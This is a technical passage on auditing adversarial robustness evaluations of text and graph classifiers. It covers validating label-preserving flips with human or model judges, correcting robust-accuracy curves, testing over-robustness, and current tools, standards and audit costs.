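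In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human-labelled items narrow the whole interval to less than 10 points. The corrected share in that example is zero, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. An evaluator whose attack produces both valid and invalid flips will usually need more labels.

A judge's error rates on one attack may not apply to another. The judge could spot every antonym but miss subtle changes in a paraphrase. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify any calibration shared across models and to report the judge's error rates with confidence intervals. It also warns that a small remaining bias can reverse a close comparison. Evaluators who rank attacks should therefore calibrate the judge on each attack separately.

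### Auditing changes to graphs

For graphs, the audit depends on what determines the label. If a program can compute the label, the evaluator can check every successful attack, so there is no sampling error. A domain rule can do the same for part of the problem. In a fraud graph, for example, the rule might be that new neighbours don't change an account's label. The rule itself may be wrong, so someone who knows the application should approve it before the attack runs.

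If there is no such rule, as with citation networks, the evaluator can run the same attack on synthetic graphs with a known label rule. These block-model graphs should match the real graph's degrees and cover several levels of feature quality. Suppose an attack fools the network on 50% of nodes, and the reference keeps its answer on 40% of those nodes when features are weak and on 90% when they are strong. Genuine errors then occur on 20% to 45% of all nodes. Such a range would indicate how much the real result might shrink, but it couldn't be used to correct that result.

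Evaluators should also report results separately for nodes with few neighbours and nodes with many, because these results differed widely in the benchmark by Ngo and colleagues. An average for the whole graph has to weight each group by its size. Suppose attacks succeed on 80% of nodes with one or two neighbours (40% of the graph), 50% of those with three to five (another 40%) and 10% of the rest (20%). The average is then 54%, whereas weighting the groups equally would give 47%.

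Results also vary with training, because targets in the same graph share one network. Ngo and colleagues therefore split each dataset randomly five times and trained the network three times on each split.

### Reporting a curve

The audit can correct a whole budget curve if the evaluator records how many changes each flip needed. Here are the invented numbers again, with the 760 flips and the sample of 200 divided by budget:

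| Words changed | New flips | Flips in the sample | Of these, label kept | Robust accuracy before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 190 | 50 | 30 | 76.0% | 83.6% |
| 2–3 | 285 | 75 | 52 | 47.5% | 63.8% |
| 4–5 | 171 | 45 | 34 | 30.4% | 50.9% |
| 6–10 | 114 | 30 | 24 | 19.0% | 41.8% |

Each point on the curve is less certain than the overall figure because it comes from a smaller group. The corrected curve may also be too high at larger budgets, because a text whose one-word flip was invalid might have a valid flip with three changes.

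A real set of curves shows why one attack is not enough. Ngo and colleagues attacked two undefended networks, GCN and GraphSAGE, on a large collection of arXiv papers. The table gives the share of targets misclassified at test time, by the number of edge changes:

| Attack | Network | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | GCN | 36.7% | 48.7% | 56.0% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| SGA | GraphSAGE | 40.7% | 56.0% | 63.3% | 72.0% | 71.3% |
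| PR-BCD | GCN | 23.3% | 34.0% | 38.0% | 40.7% | 39.3% |
| PR-BCD | GraphSAGE | 20.7% | 24.7% | 22.0% | 24.7% | 28.0% |

GraphSAGE looks more robust than GCN under PR-BCD and less robust under SGA. Robustness concerns the worst case, so the SGA results are the better guide. A target should count as misclassified if either attack succeeds.

Some of the attack success curves fall as the budget grows. A true worst-case curve can't fall, so the dips come from the search or from variation between runs. An evaluator can remove them by counting each successful attack as a success at all larger budgets too.

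A report of the invented result might read: "With up to ten words replaced, 50 candidates per word and 500 queries per text, robust accuracy was 19.0% before readers checked 200 of the 760 flips and 41.8% after (95% range 37% to 47%)." The report should also include the voting rule and whether the search continued after an invalid flip.

### Tests in which the label should change

Testing for over-robustness requires altered texts on which the classifier kept its answer. The audit's 60 rejected flips can't be used, because the classifier changed its answer on all of them. Attacks normally discard the texts where the answer stayed the same, but an evaluator can save a random sample of them and ask readers whether the correct label has changed. This takes little extra work. However, the sample may contain few texts whose label has clearly changed, so contrast sets written by people are still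 useful.

For graphs, the evaluator can use counting tasks or block-model graphs and keep the edits that change the reference's answer. In either case, the evaluator should report both how often the classifier keeps its answer when the correct answer stays the same and how often it switches to the new correct answer when the correct answer changes.

### Tools and standards in 2025 and 2026

*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes a new IBM library that measures how well each type of edit preserves meaning. It contains 68 text edits in 11 families, from typing errors to paraphrases. A fixed seed exactly reproduces the edits that don't use a model, so two studies that report "typos" can use the same ones. The library also marks edits that add hidden instructions or alter the task, so evaluators can leave them out.

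A language model judged whether 313 edited texts meant the same as the originals. It accepted all the formatting changes and 74% of the word changes. On average, it accepted 67% of changes meant to preserve meaning and 15% of those known to alter it, so it can tell the two apart to some extent. But all the edits came from six short inputs, and the judge accepted a version of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The rates are useful for finding suspicious edits, but they can't replace an audit of a test's own texts. They also apply only to single edits, while an attack may chain several.

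Tran reports that swapping easily confused words, such as "their" and "there", changed about fifty answers on each model but barely changed average accuracy, because some wrong answers became right and offset the new errors. An evaluator should therefore report how many answers become wrong and how many become right.

*The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) remains a practical template for the human part of an audit. Each sheet covers one experimental design, so blind labels and side-by-side ratings of meaning would need separate sheets. *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) notes that researchers can fill in most of such a sheet before the study starts. The questions it selects include the sample's statistical power, the evaluators' training and what the evaluators see.

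Formal standards are less helpful. ISO (2025) published a draft, ISO/IEC 24029-3, on statistical tests of neural networks' robustness. It requires organisations to set and justify pass thresholds before the assessment and to document how they altered the data. It recommends describing the type and intensity of each perturbation and using pairs of inputs that differ only in the property under test. It also allows the expected response to be a changed output, which makes tests of over-robustness possible. But the clause on adversarial robustness is two sentences long and specifies only the misclassification rate under "a fixed maximum input perturbation". It doesn't mention checking the label or testing several budgets. ISO lists the document as still under development, with voting closed.

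Other guidance mostly concerns ordinary benchmarks. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 2026 on a draft about testing language models. Singapore AISI's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) explicitly excludes adversarial testing. In Europe, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* pages list a draft standard on accuracy and robustness dated January 2027. DIN also opened a separate project on accuracy in August 2026. For now, researchers have to choose their own rules for checking labels.

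### When the checks are worth their cost

The median automatic edit in Tran's library takes about 24 microseconds, so a developer can rerun thousands of edits after every change to a classifier. The results are good for spotting sudden drops in performance, because the old and new versions are tested on the same edits. They are less reliable for ranking different classifiers if some of the edits change the correct label.

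Human checks of short texts are affordable. Morris and colleagues paid $0.06 per answer in 2020. At that rate, five answers for each of 200 flips and 100 untouched texts would cost $90, before platform fees. Fair pay today would probably cost several times as much, and even more for long reviews or specialist topics. Comparing ten attacks on five datasets would take 50 checks of this size, so evaluators may have to limit the full check to the comparisons that matter most.

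A classifier that meets its robust accuracy target without an audit doesn't need one to show that it passes, because removing invalid flips can only raise robust accuracy. If an audit is needed, an evaluator can start by checking 50 flips. In the invented example, if 35 of them keep their label, robust accuracy is between about 32% and 52%, which is low enough to reject a classifier that needs 80%.

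Edits that should preserve the label by design, such as invisible characters, need only a brief check. If readers find no changed labels in a random sample of 60 successful attacks, the true rate of changed labels among successful attacks is probably below 5%. Word swaps and free rewrites need the larger audit whenever someone wants to publish a success rate or rank classifiers by it.
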